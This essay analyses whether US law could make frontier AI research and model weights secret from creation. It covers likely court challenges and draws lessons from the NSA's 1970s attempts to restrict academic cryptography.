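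Nuclear law also doesn't reach AI models' other dangerous capabilities. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from providing its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to foreign persons, including its own foreign employees. The America First Policy Institute says the department reportedly acted after learning that users could get around the limits on the models' cyber capabilities. In response, Anthropic withdrew both models from all users. The law firm Paul, Weiss observed afterwards that there was "no overarching set of federal regulations" for AI.

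Zhang and Henderson wonder whether restricting information is still the right approach if ordinary people can use a model to reconstruct nuclear secrets, and suggest that governments might concentrate on later steps towards a weapon. That is reasonable for bombs, which need scarce material, but a rival that learns a training method may only need to run it on chips it already owns. Mark and Scher treat the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for classifying AI research and stress that an agency's authority must come from Congress. Congress would have to pass a new law to make a company's training method secret from the moment an engineer thought of it.

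## Court challenges a statute for AI would face

Universities, publishers and AI companies would probably challenge a born-classified law for AI in court soon after it passed. Mark and Scher finished the first version of their paper on such lawsuits in September 2025 and have since published a more cautious revision, *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark 2025). They wrote in the original summary that the First Amendment "likely protects" model algorithms, but in the new abstract they write only that it "may provide some degree of protection" for algorithms or outputs. They keep their main distinction, that algorithms have a stronger claim to protection than weights.

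Readers should not rely too heavily on either version. Mark, a research fellow, did most of the work, supervised by staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute says the subject is outside its team's expertise and describes the analysis as a starting point.

### Whether an agency could act without Congress

A court would first ask whether the agency imposing the secrecy had the authority to do so. Under the *major questions doctrine*, an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress before it decides a matter of great economic or political importance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Environmental Protection Agency had relied on its power to set standards based on the "best system of emission reduction" to push coal plants into generating less power or subsidising cleaner sources. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine and held that this general phrase did not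 authorise the agency to restructure the energy market. Mark and Scher have no doubt that AI regulation would also raise a major question, since private investment in AI exceeded $100 billion in 2024.

The government could answer that judges should apply the doctrine less strictly to national security, as Justice Brett Kavanaugh suggested in 2025. That argument might work for a small measure, but it would be risky to rely on it for a rule that makes a whole industry's research secret.

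The second decision, *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), would matter even after Congress passed a law. For forty years courts had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Judges now decide for themselves what the statute means, though they may still give weight to an agency's view if it is thorough, well reasoned and consistent over time. If Congress made "all data concerning" frontier AI models secret, and officials claimed that this included chip designs or a student's experiment on a small model, a judge would decide whether they were right. The Atomic Energy Commission extended its reading of "all data" for decades with hardly any interference from the courts, but an AI agency could not expect the same freedom.

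According to Mark and Scher, Congress does not need to spell out every measure, but the statute must make clear that the agency has the power to classify research. The safest statute would state that it applies to private people, which subjects it covers, and whether the government can ask for an injunction.

A President unwilling to wait for Congress might use the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the government direct private industry to meet defence needs. President Biden cited it in Executive Order 14110, his 2023 order on AI. Nobody had challenged the order in court by the time President Trump revoked it, so its legal basis remains untested.

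The Act is a weak basis for secrecy because Congress wrote it to secure supplies. It lets the President put government orders ahead of private contracts, stop people from hoarding scarce materials, and collect information. Mark and Scher think a generous court might let the government make cloud companies give priority to government-vetted customers. Advanced chips might count as scarce materials, but weights are software that anyone who has them can copy. The government might require a company to report a large training run, but its power to collect information does not let it forbid the company to tell anyone else.

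### Three cases about code

If Congress gave the agency clear authority, the challengers would turn to the First Amendment. American courts have never settled how far it protects software, but they would look to three cases from around 2000 for guidance.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it with a paper explaining it. Export rules treated encryption software as a weapon, so he needed a licence. In 1996 a federal district court held that his source code, the version of a program that people write and read, was speech. A panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court agreed in May 1999 and ruled that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint.

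Later that year, the Ninth Circuit decided to rehear the case before a larger group of judges and withdrew the panel's opinion. The government loosened its encryption rules in January 2000, before any rehearing, and in 2003 a district judge dismissed Bernstein's remaining claims because officials were not threatening to enforce the rules against him. Mark and Scher write that the government withdrew the case before the Supreme Court could consider it, which is not quite accurate. *Bernstein* is a weaker precedent than their account implies, because the appeals court's opinion has no legal force even in its own region. As in the *Progressive* case, the government gave up before a higher court could make a lasting rule.

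In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a law professor in Ohio wanted to post encryption programs on his website. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But the court added that judges weighing the government's reasons for restricting code should consider what the code can do. It sent the case back to the lower court because the export rules had since changed.

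*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) shows how much that second point matters. Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, had posted a program that removed the copy protection from DVDs. The Second Circuit accepted that the program was speech but still upheld an order forbidding him to post it. The court reasoned that the law targeted what the program did to DVDs rather than any idea it expressed.

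Courts treat a law of this kind as *content-neutral* and apply *intermediate scrutiny*, under which the law must be substantially related to an important government interest. A law that singles out a subject or a message is *content-based* and faces *strict scrutiny*, under which the government must have a compelling interest and restrict little more speech than it needs to. Since *Corley*, the government has usually won. Mark and Scher cite the case of an engineer indicted for exporting nuclear simulation software, who failed in 2008 to defeat the indictment by arguing that code is speech. They also cite later rulings that upheld restrictions on computer files for making guns.

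All of these files did something when a machine ran them. A paper on how to train a model only explains the method to a reader, so the government could not rely on *Corley* to suppress the paper.

### Research, algorithms and weights

Mark and Scher think the First Amendment certainly protects academic research on AI and probably protects commercial research, though perhaps less strongly. They think it also protects training algorithms. Engineers write them in a readable language, discuss them with colleagues and learn many of them in graduate courses.

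Mark and Scher think weights are probably not protected as speech. A large model may have trillions of them, and people don't discuss them individually. The weights instruct a machine, so they resemble object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Mark and Scher compare the parts of an AI system to the plans of a skyscraper, in which the elevator shafts are functional and the façade is expressive. A critic could answer, as they acknowledge, that a language model's whole function is to produce expression, so its functional and expressive parts can't be separated.

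The conclusion about weights may be right, but little case law supports it. Mark and Scher rely on the claim that the Ninth Circuit refused to protect object code, but the *Bernstein* panel expressly left that question open. Corley posted his program as both source and object code, and the Second Circuit treated it as speech. Researchers also publish weights so that others can study how a model works, a purpose closer to Bernstein's than to that of a commercial service. Perhaps for these reasons, Mark and Scher advise legislators to assume that courts will protect AI models strongly.

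AI systems now write some research themselves, which raises the question of whose speech it is. Salib (2024) argues that AI outputs are nobody's protected speech. He is replying to scholars such as Madeline Lamo and Ryan Calo, who treat outputs as the speech of the people who programmed the system, and Toni Massaro and Helen Norton, who find nothing in existing law that rules out free-speech rights for a sufficiently complex AI. Mark and Scher argue that a person who uses a model to write something is speaking through it, but that the model has no rights of its own. On that view, Congress would run less risk of losing in court if it restricted a method that an AI agent had found and nobody had read. If an engineer then decided to publish the method under her own name, it would probably be her speech.

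A secrecy law that covered research would be what Mark and Scher call a "classic prior restraint", and the government would have to prove a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. They point out that the classified label alone did not stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, and that the restraint began when the government went to court. But if publication is also a crime, most researchers would obey the label without waiting for an injunction.

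Prosecution might be easier to defend than an injunction. In the Pentagon Papers case, Justice Byron White voted against stopping the newspapers but wrote that he could uphold criminal convictions on facts that would not justify an injunction. A court might therefore strike down the part of an AI law that allows injunctions and leave the penalties in place, which would let the government punish a disclosure but not block it beforehand.

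### The government's best case

A government lawyer would first argue that if a published method helped someone build a system that killed millions of people, no later court order could undo the harm. Judge Warren accepted a similar argument in *The Progressive*.

Challengers would point out that some of the methods behind a frontier model are public. The government could repeat its argument from *The Progressive*, which Zhang and Henderson quote, that the danger lay in concepts "never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". A laboratory's full training recipe could be secret in the same sense, even if each step had been published.

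A carefully written AI statute could also answer one of the objections that defeated the government in 1971. White stressed that the Pentagon Papers injunction lacked "express and appropriately limited congressional authorization", which such a statute could supply. The strict test that Mark and Scher apply comes from Justice Stewart's separate opinion in that case. The short opinion of the Court held only that the government had not met its heavy burden, so a later court would have some room to adjust the test for a danger that the justices of 1971 had not imagined.

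The best recent precedent is *TikTok v. Garland*, from January 2025. The Supreme Court upheld, without dissent, a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose the American market. The Court assumed the law affected speech but treated it as content-neutral, since Congress could act to stop China from collecting data on some 170 million American users. The company objected that the government had not shown that China had used the app this way. The Court replied that legislators often have to forecast events, and it deferred to the government's reasonable prediction about a foreign threat.

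In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Court had shown similar deference. It let the government forbid Americans to train designated terrorist groups in peaceful conflict resolution, without requiring proof that the training would lead to a particular attack. Mark and Scher think the ruling would help a government defend restrictions on models that could assist with biological weapons, but would help less with restrictions based on more abstract fears about losing control of AI.

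These two precedents apply better to a control on model weights than to a ban on publishing research. The TikTok law changed who could own a platform, and users remained free to post the same videos elsewhere. In *Holder*, the Court noted that people could still speak independently in support of the groups. A born-classified law, by contrast, would stop an independent author from publishing her idea anywhere. The TikTok judgment also rested entirely on the public record. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that he was pleased the Court had not considered the secret evidence, which the challengers' lawyers could not see. An agency defending a secrecy law for AI would probably want to rely on such evidence.

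### The challengers' best case

Challengers would say the harm is speculative. Before a published training method can cause a disaster, a hostile group has to notice it, obtain enough chips, train a model that works, and use the model successfully. If each of those four steps had a 50% chance of success (an invented figure), the chance of disaster would be about 6%. That might be a very good reason for a law, but nobody could say the disaster would "surely" follow from publication.

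In September 2025 Mark and Scher wrote that nobody had yet demonstrated destruction by AI, whereas everyone in 1979 knew what a hydrogen bomb could do. The government could now offer newer evidence, including the cyber capabilities that reportedly led it to restrict two of Anthropic's models in June 2026. Evidence that a finished model is dangerous helps the government most if it wants to control that model. To suppress a particular method, it would still have to connect the danger to that method.

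Foreign research would make it harder for the government to convince a judge that a restriction prevents the harm it describes. If a Chinese laboratory has already posted a method online, an American law that stops an American professor from teaching it would not keep it from China. Warren's distinction between rumour and official confirmation would help the government less here, since rivals can test many published methods for themselves.

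A court could strike down the law for vague wording even if the danger were real. A criminal law is unconstitutional if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, and courts are stricter about this when the law restricts speech. Warren rejected such a challenge to the nuclear definition in 1979, finding it clear enough as applied to Morland's article. Few people would doubt that an article on how a hydrogen bomb works concerns the design of atomic weapons, but a student who has made a small model learn faster would have much more reason to wonder whether she had produced data about frontier AI.

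Congress could reduce the problem by punishing only people who intend harm. The Espionage Act's broad phrase "national defense" survived a vagueness challenge in *Gorin v. United States* partly because the Act had an intent requirement. Such a requirement would protect the student from prison but not from an injunction, which depends on what she is about to publish and not on why.

A court can also strike down a whole law if it forbids a substantial amount of protected speech compared with what the government may legitimately restrict. A clause broad enough to make a newspaper's review of a chatbot secret would be easy to challenge on this ground, and challengers would not need to show that their own research was harmless. Mark and Scher therefore advise against blanket bans on research. A narrower law would still be a prior restraint when officials enforced it by injunction, so the government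 would still have to meet the test for prior restraints, though it would have a better chance of doing so.

The challengers' argument is stronger against a law covering the whole subject. The outcome is much harder to predict for an order covering one unpublished method, if officials had test results for it and no sign that it had been published abroad.

### Trade secrets and compensation

A company that lost a free speech challenge could still seek compensation under the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property for this purpose.

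AI companies have more reason than most to use this argument. Musser (2026) explains in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* that copyright probably does not cover weights, because a mathematical process produces them rather than a human author. Patent law excludes abstract ideas, which may include a new algorithm. Companies must therefore rely on trade secrecy for much of what they own.

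Musser discusses laws that force companies to publish their secrets. In December 2025, Elon Musk's xAI sued to block a California law requiring developers to describe their training data in general terms. A federal court refused to suspend the law in March 2026 because xAI had not shown that the descriptions threatened any trade secret, and xAI appealed. A law requiring more detailed disclosure might fare worse in court, since publishing a trade secret ends its legal protection.

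A born-classified law has the opposite effect, because it keeps the method secret from competitors. The company would have to argue that it had lost the use of its property. Courts would first ask whether the law had eliminated all of the property's economic value. If not, they would apply the three factors from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. City of New York* (1978): the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations when it invested, and the "character" of the government's action.

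If the company could keep training models with its method, it would probably lose this claim, since the method would retain most of its value. A small company with no cleared staff might be unable to use the method at all, which would make its claim much stronger. A claim would also be stronger if investors paid for the research before the law passed, because they could reasonably have expected to profit from it, whereas later investors would have had a warning.

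The company's claim would be stronger if the government copied the nuclear permit rules and made the company license a method to competitors. In *Monsanto*, the Environmental Protection Agency had used one company's data to approve rival pesticides, and the Court required compensation for data the company had submitted under a statutory promise of secrecy.

A successful claim would usually lead to a payment rather than an end to the secrecy, so the law needs a way to make that payment. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly*, a federal appeals court struck down an entire Massachusetts law that would have revealed the ingredients of cigarettes. Musser attributes the ruling to the law's lack of any means of compensation. A federal law is less likely to fail for this reason, because owners can usually sue the United States for the value of what it took. Musser recommends including arbitration in the statute,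 which the Supreme Court accepted in *Monsanto*. Arbitration would at least give companies a place to argue about value, although inventors under patent secrecy orders have struggled to prove their losses.

The government might also avoid paying compensation if it could show that it acted in an emergency, though that exception suits a sudden order better than a permanent secrecy law. A claim for compensation would not help a university researcher who had wanted to publish her method for free, because she would have no lost profits to claim. She would have to rely on the First Amendment.

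### Hearings and rulemaking

The Constitution also requires fair procedure before the government takes away someone's property or liberty. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts weigh how much the person stands to lose, how likely the procedure is to produce a mistake, and how much a better procedure would burden the government. A fair procedure normally includes notice, a hearing, and an impartial decision-maker.

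Under born secrecy, the restriction begins when someone has the idea, so the government can hardly hold a hearing first. Courts allow the government to act before a hearing in an emergency. In 1908 the Supreme Court let officials seize diseased food and have the owner contest the seizure afterwards. Mark and Scher expect courts to be similarly tolerant if a licensed AI model posed an imminent danger, and they think a secrecy law could largely copy the nuclear procedures.

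Copying the nuclear rules would carry over some defects, above all the lack of a deadline for decisions about privately developed information. When people must get permission before speaking, the Supreme Court has required clear standards, a prompt decision and access to a court, and has made the government justify any refusal. An AI law that made an author wait indefinitely would conflict with several of these requirements. Congress could set a deadline of perhaps thirty days, after which the author could publish unless the agency had gone to court. It could also provide for an independent judge with a security clearance and let authors take part in their own cases, which Morland could not do.

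Notice is a harder problem, because researchers would get no warning from a classified list of restricted methods, and publishing the list would help rivals. Officials could instead notify only the people who hold a method, and restrict it from that point. This would be fairer and easier to defend in court, but the method would no longer be born classified, because an official would have decided to make it secret.

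Mark and Scher see little risk from other constitutional claims. No court has recognised a fundamental right to technological innovation. A company could argue that officials had singled it out, but it would have to show that they had no rational reason for doing so. The agency should therefore record why it restricted one company's method and not a competitor's.

The statute would also need regulations defining its terms and telling people how to apply for permission, and ordinary rulemaking is slow. Mark and Scher give the following times for a significant rule:

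| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| White House budget office reviews the proposed rule | Up to 90 days |
| Public comments on it | 30 to 60 days, or 180 for a complex rule |
| Budget office reviews the final rule | Up to 90 days |

If both reviews take the full time, they total 210 to 240 days, or 360 for a complex rule, not counting the time to draft the rule and answer comments. If the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, it will roughly halve in 240 days, so a limit set in the proposed rule would be badly out of date by the time the final version appeared.

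An agency that wants to collect the same information from ten or more people must also get approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act. Mark and Scher estimate that this takes up to 208 days, but the steps they list add up to 268 days because their total leaves out the last 60-day review. Some of these steps could happen alongside the rulemaking.

Congress can exempt the agency from most of these steps, as Mark and Scher recommend. The ordinary rules already make exceptions for military and foreign affairs, and for "good cause" such as an emergency. According to a 2012 government survey they cite, agencies issued about a third of their rules without advance notice. But a court blocked the federal Covid-19 mask mandate for public transport partly because health officials had misused the good-cause exception. An express exemption would therefore be safer.

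An agency that skips public comment to move quickly loses one of its few ways to find out that researchers cannot understand its definitions. Judges can also still strike down a hurried rule as "arbitrary and capricious" if the agency ignored an important part of the problem. Congress could let emergency rules take effect at once but expire after a few months unless the agency had taken comments. Temporary rules would suit a law whose definitions will need frequent revision anyway.

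### Three possible laws compared

The table assumes that Congress has passed an explicit statute and officials can enforce it by injunction. The ratings are based on Mark and Scher's analysis and the cases above. No court has ruled on a secrecy law for AI, so even the ratings with "fairly high" confidence are predictions of how courts would rule.

| Challenge | All AI research | Named methods | Weights only | Confidence |
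|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Judges would decide many doubtful cases | Defensible if the statute gives clear criteria for naming a method | Defensible if the statute defines the models it covers | High that Congress must act; moderate on the details |
| Free speech | Would probably fail | Could survive for an unpublished method with strong evidence of danger | Has the best chance, especially if courts treat weights as functional | Fairly high for all research; low for named methods; moderate for weights |
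| Vagueness and breadth | Very exposed, since it covers harmless speech | Depends on whether researchers can see the list | Fairly safe with a numerical limit and an exception for published weights | Fairly high for all research; moderate for the others |
| Taking of trade secrets | Many claims, some of them strong | Claims depend on whether owners can keep using their methods | Weak claims from companies that sell access; better ones from companies that had planned to release weights | Low, because the known cases mostly concern forced disclosure |
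| Fair procedure | Hard to give notice or prompt hearings to so many people | Workable if officials notify each holder | Workable, since developers know which models they have trained | Moderate |
| Rulemaking delay | Severe without an exemption | Serious, because the list needs frequent changes | Smaller, though the numerical limit will become outdated | High that delay is a problem; moderate on its length |

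## How researchers and companies resist

Opponents of a born-classified law for AI would act before a court ruled on it. They could lobby Congress, go to the press or keep publishing, and officials might give up before any bill reached a vote. Something similar happened with cryptography, the making of codes, in the late 1970s. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, wanted powers over private cryptography like those the government has over nuclear information, but he ended up with a system that was voluntary for researchers.

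### The letter of July 1977

Governments bought most cipher equipment in the 1970s, and the NSA was used to having cryptography largely to itself in the United States. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published *New Directions in Cryptography*. In older systems, two people had to share a secret key before they could exchange coded messages. Diffie and Hellman proposed using two related keys. Anyone can use the first to lock a message, but only the recipient has the second, which unlocks it. This would let strangers communicate securely, which was important for computer networks.

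The NSA accepted in an internal account, quoted in Corrigan-Gibbs's history of the dispute (2014), that the two men had no access to classified material. It still "regarded the technique as classified", although no statute supported that view.

In July 1977, Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which had published Hellman's work and was about to hold a conference where Hellman and his students would present more. Meyer warned that publishing such papers might break the arms export rules, which treated cryptographic equipment as a weapon. He gave only his home address, but reporters from the journal *Science* found out that he worked for the NSA. A Senate committee later concluded that he had written on his own initiative, but researchers could not know that at the time, and the letter alarmed them just as an official threat would have.

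Hellman asked Stanford's lawyer, John Schwartz, whether he could go ahead. He told Schwartz that he had already asked NSA staff which areas to stay out of, and they had refused to tell him. Schwartz concluded that neither the executive order on classification nor the Atomic Energy Act applied. That left the arms export law, but he doubted that a prosecution under it for publishing research would survive a First Amendment challenge. As Hellman remembers it, Schwartz added that Stanford would defend him in court but could not go to jail for him.

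Schwartz also advised against letting the two graduate students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig, present their own papers, because the university would find it harder to justify paying their legal bills. At first they wanted to speak anyway, but after talking to their families they agreed to stand on stage while Hellman spoke for them. The session took place on October 10, 1977, and the government did nothing.

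### The Davida and Nicolai orders

In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a professor there. Six months later the patent office put the invention under a secrecy order and warned Davida by letter that he could go to prison for disclosing it. According to *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982), the letter gave no justification for the order, no indication of how long it would last and no instructions for appealing.

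Carl Nicolai and three other inventors received a similar order in the same month, April 1978. They had designed the Phasorphone, a voice scrambler for radio and telephone calls that would cost about $100. According to Time, the NSA had first offered them research contracts and then asked them to become consultants, but they refused both times. Several companies had already expressed interest in the product, according to Reason's *Data Privacy*.

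Both cases caused an uproar. The government lifted Davida's order in June and the Phasorphone order in October. Most inventors under secrecy orders wait far longer, and few have the support of a university chancellor or a national magazine.

The NSA's director, Vice Admiral Bobby Inman, defended the two orders differently. He called the Davida order a bureaucratic error by middle managers, since the material had already appeared in the open literature. The House Committee on Government Operations (1980) rejected this excuse in *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas*, because the law makes the agency's head responsible for requesting an order.

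Inman had approved the Phasorphone order himself. An internal NSA history, quoted in a reader's comment on Schneier (2021), *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s*, shows that his staff disagreed about it. The research directorate and the directorate that protects American communications both opposed secrecy. One official, Howard Rosenblum, wrote that so many similar systems were already public that it was "too late to try to close the door". The directorate that intercepts foreign signals wanted the order, and Inman chose to "err on the side of national security".

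The episode illustrates how a born-classified rule might work in a doubtful case. Two of the three groups of experts thought the invention harmless, but it still became secret because the deciding official feared releasing a dangerous invention much more than restricting a harmless one. Inman later tightened the procedure by requiring a board of senior staff to agree before the NSA requested a secrecy order. By 1980 the agency had only seven orders in force, six of them on inventions from the 1930s.

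### Inman's case for a law

Inman took over the NSA in July 1977, the same week Meyer wrote his letter. He was puzzled that young academics cared so much about codes when, as he later put it, the only private buyers were drug dealers. He went to California to ask the academics why. They told him that businesses would soon need to protect their computers and that the government would not do it for them.

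He accepted the point but still thought that uncontrolled publication was dangerous. In October 1978, in the first press interview by any NSA director, he told *Science* that he would like authority similar to what the Atomic Energy Act provides. In a speech the following January, he said that the NSA could read some foreign messages only because foreign governments used weak codes, and that a published paper might show them the weakness. He added that American researchers might independently discover and publish the principles behind the government's own code machines.

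The second risk was serious because one paper might shorten the life of many code machines, which governments keep for decades. Wallerstein reports that some equipment in use in 1982 dated from soon after the Second World War, and that the NSA was designing systems meant to last through 2030.

Inman told Congress that academics had so far produced no ideas new to the government, and that his staff worried more about what the same people might discover in ten years. He said that stopping private cryptography would be "a disservice to everyone". He proposed that any limit on publication at home apply only to a central core of critical information, under criteria as clear as secrecy allowed. Under his proposal, the government would have to prove its case to a judge, perhaps in a special court, and promptly compensate anyone who lost money.

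In theory, this was fairer to private people than the nuclear law, but outsiders had to accept without evidence that publication was dangerous. Inman said the House intelligence committee had seen documented cases in which publication had caused the country to lose vital information, but that he could not describe them in public.

The bill failed anyway, and was "dead on arrival" according to the NSA account that Corrigan-Gibbs quotes. Congress wanted to free American trade from Pentagon restrictions, and President Jimmy Carter's administration disliked anything that might limit academic freedom. The strict nuclear law had passed in 1946 after a war and a spy scandal, when no private industry existed to object.

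### Voluntary review

Inman had also asked universities for a dialogue, and the American Council on Education set up the Public Cryptography Study Group, which first met in March 1980. Davida was one of its nine members, who included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel.

At the second meeting the co-chairman, Ira Michael Heyman, reported that the NSA hoped for something like the Atomic Energy Act, preferably voluntary. The members had no security clearances, so they could not check whether cryptography papers endangered anyone. They voted seven to one to consider a system of prior restraint, but had not yet decided whether they wanted one.

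They rejected compulsory review, partly because nobody had shown them enough evidence that secrecy was needed. Instead they recommended that authors send papers to the NSA when they submitted them to journals. The agency would return each paper promptly and explain any changes it wanted as far as it could. An author who disagreed could ask for a second opinion from a committee of five, two of them chosen by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser. Authors would be free to reject the advice of both the agency and the committee.

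Davida cast the only vote against the plan. He argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from practical code-making, and that a voluntary system might lead to a compulsory one. By contrast, a law review note, *Cryptography and Export Controls*, proposed replacing the arms export rules with limited prepublication review.

By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers. It objected to two and settled both cases with the authors. This is encouraging, but the count leaves out papers that authors chose not to send. Conditions for review were also unusually good. Wallerstein counts only a few dozen researchers in the field, most of whom knew each other, and fewer than 100 papers a year, which the NSA had the expertise to judge. The agency was still dissatisfied, because a "blockbuster" paper might reach a journal's reviewers before the NSA had read it.

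The system lasted about ten years. Inman recalled that it "fell apart" as the uses of cryptography multiplied. Neither the courts nor Congress ended it. It had worked among a few dozen people who knew each other and could cooperate with one agency, but it had no power over the much larger and more commercial field that followed.

### What gave the opponents leverage

Universities gave researchers lawyers and sometimes refused government terms on their behalf. When the National Science Foundation, which funds much American research, wrote a secrecy review into a grant, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology objected and negotiated different wording. It was in a good position to object because it already routinely sent its cryptography papers to the National Security Agency.

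The press helped the researchers. Hellman remembered that newspapers were "all on our side", since a threat to scientific papers looked like a threat to their own freedom. The story was also easy to tell, because a professor with a patent application is more sympathetic than an agency that cannot explain its actions.

In April 1978 the Senate intelligence committee cleared the NSA of harassing scientists, but said vague rules were discouraging scholarly work. The House Committee on Government Operations was much tougher. It found "no shred of evidence" that private ideas in cryptography were born classified, and warned that they might acquire that status "by regulation or by agreement" if Congress did nothing. It urged the NSA to stop telling authors, in effect, "We'd rather you didn't publish this, but we can't tell you why."

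The House Committee on Government Operations also published a legal opinion that the executive branch had kept private for almost two years. In May 1978 the Justice Department had concluded that the arms export rules were unconstitutional where they restrained scientists from disclosing their own cryptographic ideas. The department thought a review system with precise guidelines and proper safeguards might be lawful. Inman disagreed and said the opinion did not bind the NSA. But once it was public, any prosecutor enforcing the rules against a scientist would have had to explain why the Justice Department's opinion was wrong.

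The committee's report appeared in December 1980, after Inman's bill had failed, but it may have made a second attempt less attractive.

Commercial demand is harder to assess because it hardly existed in 1978. American exports of cryptographic devices were worth $800,000 that fiscal year and $1.8 million the next. Inman later said that for years almost nobody wanted the good systems that had become available, so the NSA lost less foreign intelligence than he had feared. The opponents won their political argument by predicting a market that did emerge, but later than either side expected.

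Cryptography work abroad mattered mainly as an argument against restrictions. Hellman wrote in 1980 that only poorer countries still lacked secure equipment, and that other nations had enough experts to build their own. He cited an estimate by the historian David Kahn that the NSA could read about 4% of the messages it intercepted, but Kahn had no access to the agency's records, so the figure deserves little weight. Hellman also thought the United States had the most to lose from weak codes because it relied on computers more than any other country. That argument has held up, and Inman came to accept it. He told Corrigan-Gibbs that if he faced the same choice again, he would ask how quickly researchers could get good systems into use.

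Researchers who resist secrecy have careers to think about, as officials do. Hellman, who has also had second thoughts, recalls deciding at the height of the dispute to forget about what was right because he would never have more influence on society.

### What the NSA kept

The NSA lost the argument about publication but kept a good deal of influence over what researchers studied and what companies sold. The dispute began in 1975, when an NSF grant holder who also worked with the NSA told an NSF official that only the NSA could legally fund cryptography research. This was a bluff, or perhaps a mistake; the NSF's lawyers could find no such law. Two NSA officials made a similar claim in 1977, citing a presidential directive. The NSF agreed to let the NSA review grant proposals but said it would not accept secret objections.

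In August 1980 the NSF told Leonard Adleman, one of the inventors of the widely used RSA encryption system, that it would not fund part of his proposal. When he asked why, he heard that it was an "interagency matter". The NSA wanted to fund the work itself. Adleman refused, fearing that the agency would classify his results and cut off his money if he objected. The NSF gave him the grant that December, but required him to notify it of anything that might need classification and delay publication for up to sixty days while officials decided.

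This is a modest form of control, and it applied to him because he had taken public money. The NSA also got the Office of Naval Research to promise to coordinate its grants. Funders rarely have to explain why they reject a proposal, so nobody can tell how much research these arrangements prevented.

The NSA could also influence cryptography through technical standards. In the 1970s the government approved the Data Encryption Standard, a method for protecting computer data that banks adopted widely. IBM designed it with a 64-bit key, the NSA wanted 48 bits, and they compromised on 56. Each additional bit doubles the number of keys an attacker must try, so the compromise made a brute-force search 256 times easier than with IBM's design, and a 48-bit key would have made it another 256 times easier. In 1979 Inman called the charge that his agency had weakened the standard "totally false". Corrigan-Gibbs,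 using records declassified since then, finds his denial misleading at best.

Export licences were probably even more useful. *Export Control* says they proved "remarkably effective" at reducing the use of cryptography inside the United States as well as abroad. The dispute over these licences continued until 2000 and included Daniel Bernstein's lawsuit.

### Andreessen's account

On the journalist Bari Weiss's podcast in December 2024, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen described meetings with members of the Biden administration that spring. By his account, he told them that they could not lock AI down because the mathematics was public and universities taught it everywhere. He said they replied that the government had classified whole areas of physics during the Cold War and could do the same to the mathematics underneath AI if it decided it had to.

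Andreessen did not name the officials, and no public record of the conversation is known. He had reasons to tell the story as he did, since his firm invests in AI companies and he had backed Donald Trump in the election. Still, an official might well have said something of the kind to win an argument.

The account is weak evidence of a plan, however, because the administration's published policy suggested otherwise. In July 2024 the Commerce Department advised the government to monitor models with downloadable weights but not to restrict them for the time being. That October, a presidential memorandum arranged classified tests of AI models but did not make private research secret.

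The remark's account of history is also shaky, because officials had released the basic science of atomic energy by 1953. Classifying the mathematics of AI would therefore go further than the nuclear precedent, and would mean trying to withdraw material that is already in students' textbooks.

### What people in AI have said

AI companies rarely address born secrecy directly in their public statements. They tend to ask for better security and closer contact with the government. In March 2025 Anthropic urged the White House to set up classified channels between AI laboratories and intelligence agencies and to speed up security clearances for people in the industry. These measures would help companies learn what the government knows about threats to them, but would not make the companies' own discoveries secret by law, so a company could support them and still oppose born secrecy.

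Developers who release their weights have the most to lose from classification. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued in July 2024 that keeping models closed would not keep them from hostile governments, because those governments are good at stealing files and a model fits on a thumb drive. He thought it would mostly deprive smaller companies and universities of access. This applies Hellman's argument about foreign expertise to AI, and it has the same limit. It works well against a rule for published models but less well against one for methods that a company has kept secret.

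Universities could oppose vague restrictions on unclassified work by citing a directive that President Ronald Reagan signed in 1985. It says that the results of federally funded basic research should stay unrestricted as far as possible, but it accepts classification as the proper tool where security demands control. A new statute would override the directive.

Advocates of restriction disagree among themselves. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in June 2024 that laboratories were failing to protect their algorithmic secrets, and predicted that the most important research would move into secure government facilities. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes protecting research ideas without limiting the work to people with clearances, while Scher and his colleagues would forbid much of the research. A bill for born secrecy might therefore get less support than expected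 from people who think AI is dangerous.

### Would AI researchers have more leverage?

| | Cryptography around 1980 | Frontier AI | Likely effect on resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company size | Small firms and a tiny export market | A few very large companies and many small ones | Stronger, if the large companies object |
| Government contracts | Nicolai's group refused them; many academics relied on federal grants | Large companies sell to the government but have other customers | Mixed |
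| Foreign staff | Not a central issue | Many researchers at AI companies are foreign nationals | Stronger for companies, weaker for the individuals |
| Open publication | The disputed work was public or about to be | Companies keep many of their best methods secret | Weaker |

Money is the most obvious difference. The largest AI companies can hire lobbyists and threaten to move work abroad. But they may not want to fight a law that would be harder on start-ups than on them. If the government let the large companies keep using their own methods, some might decide that secrecy benefited them.

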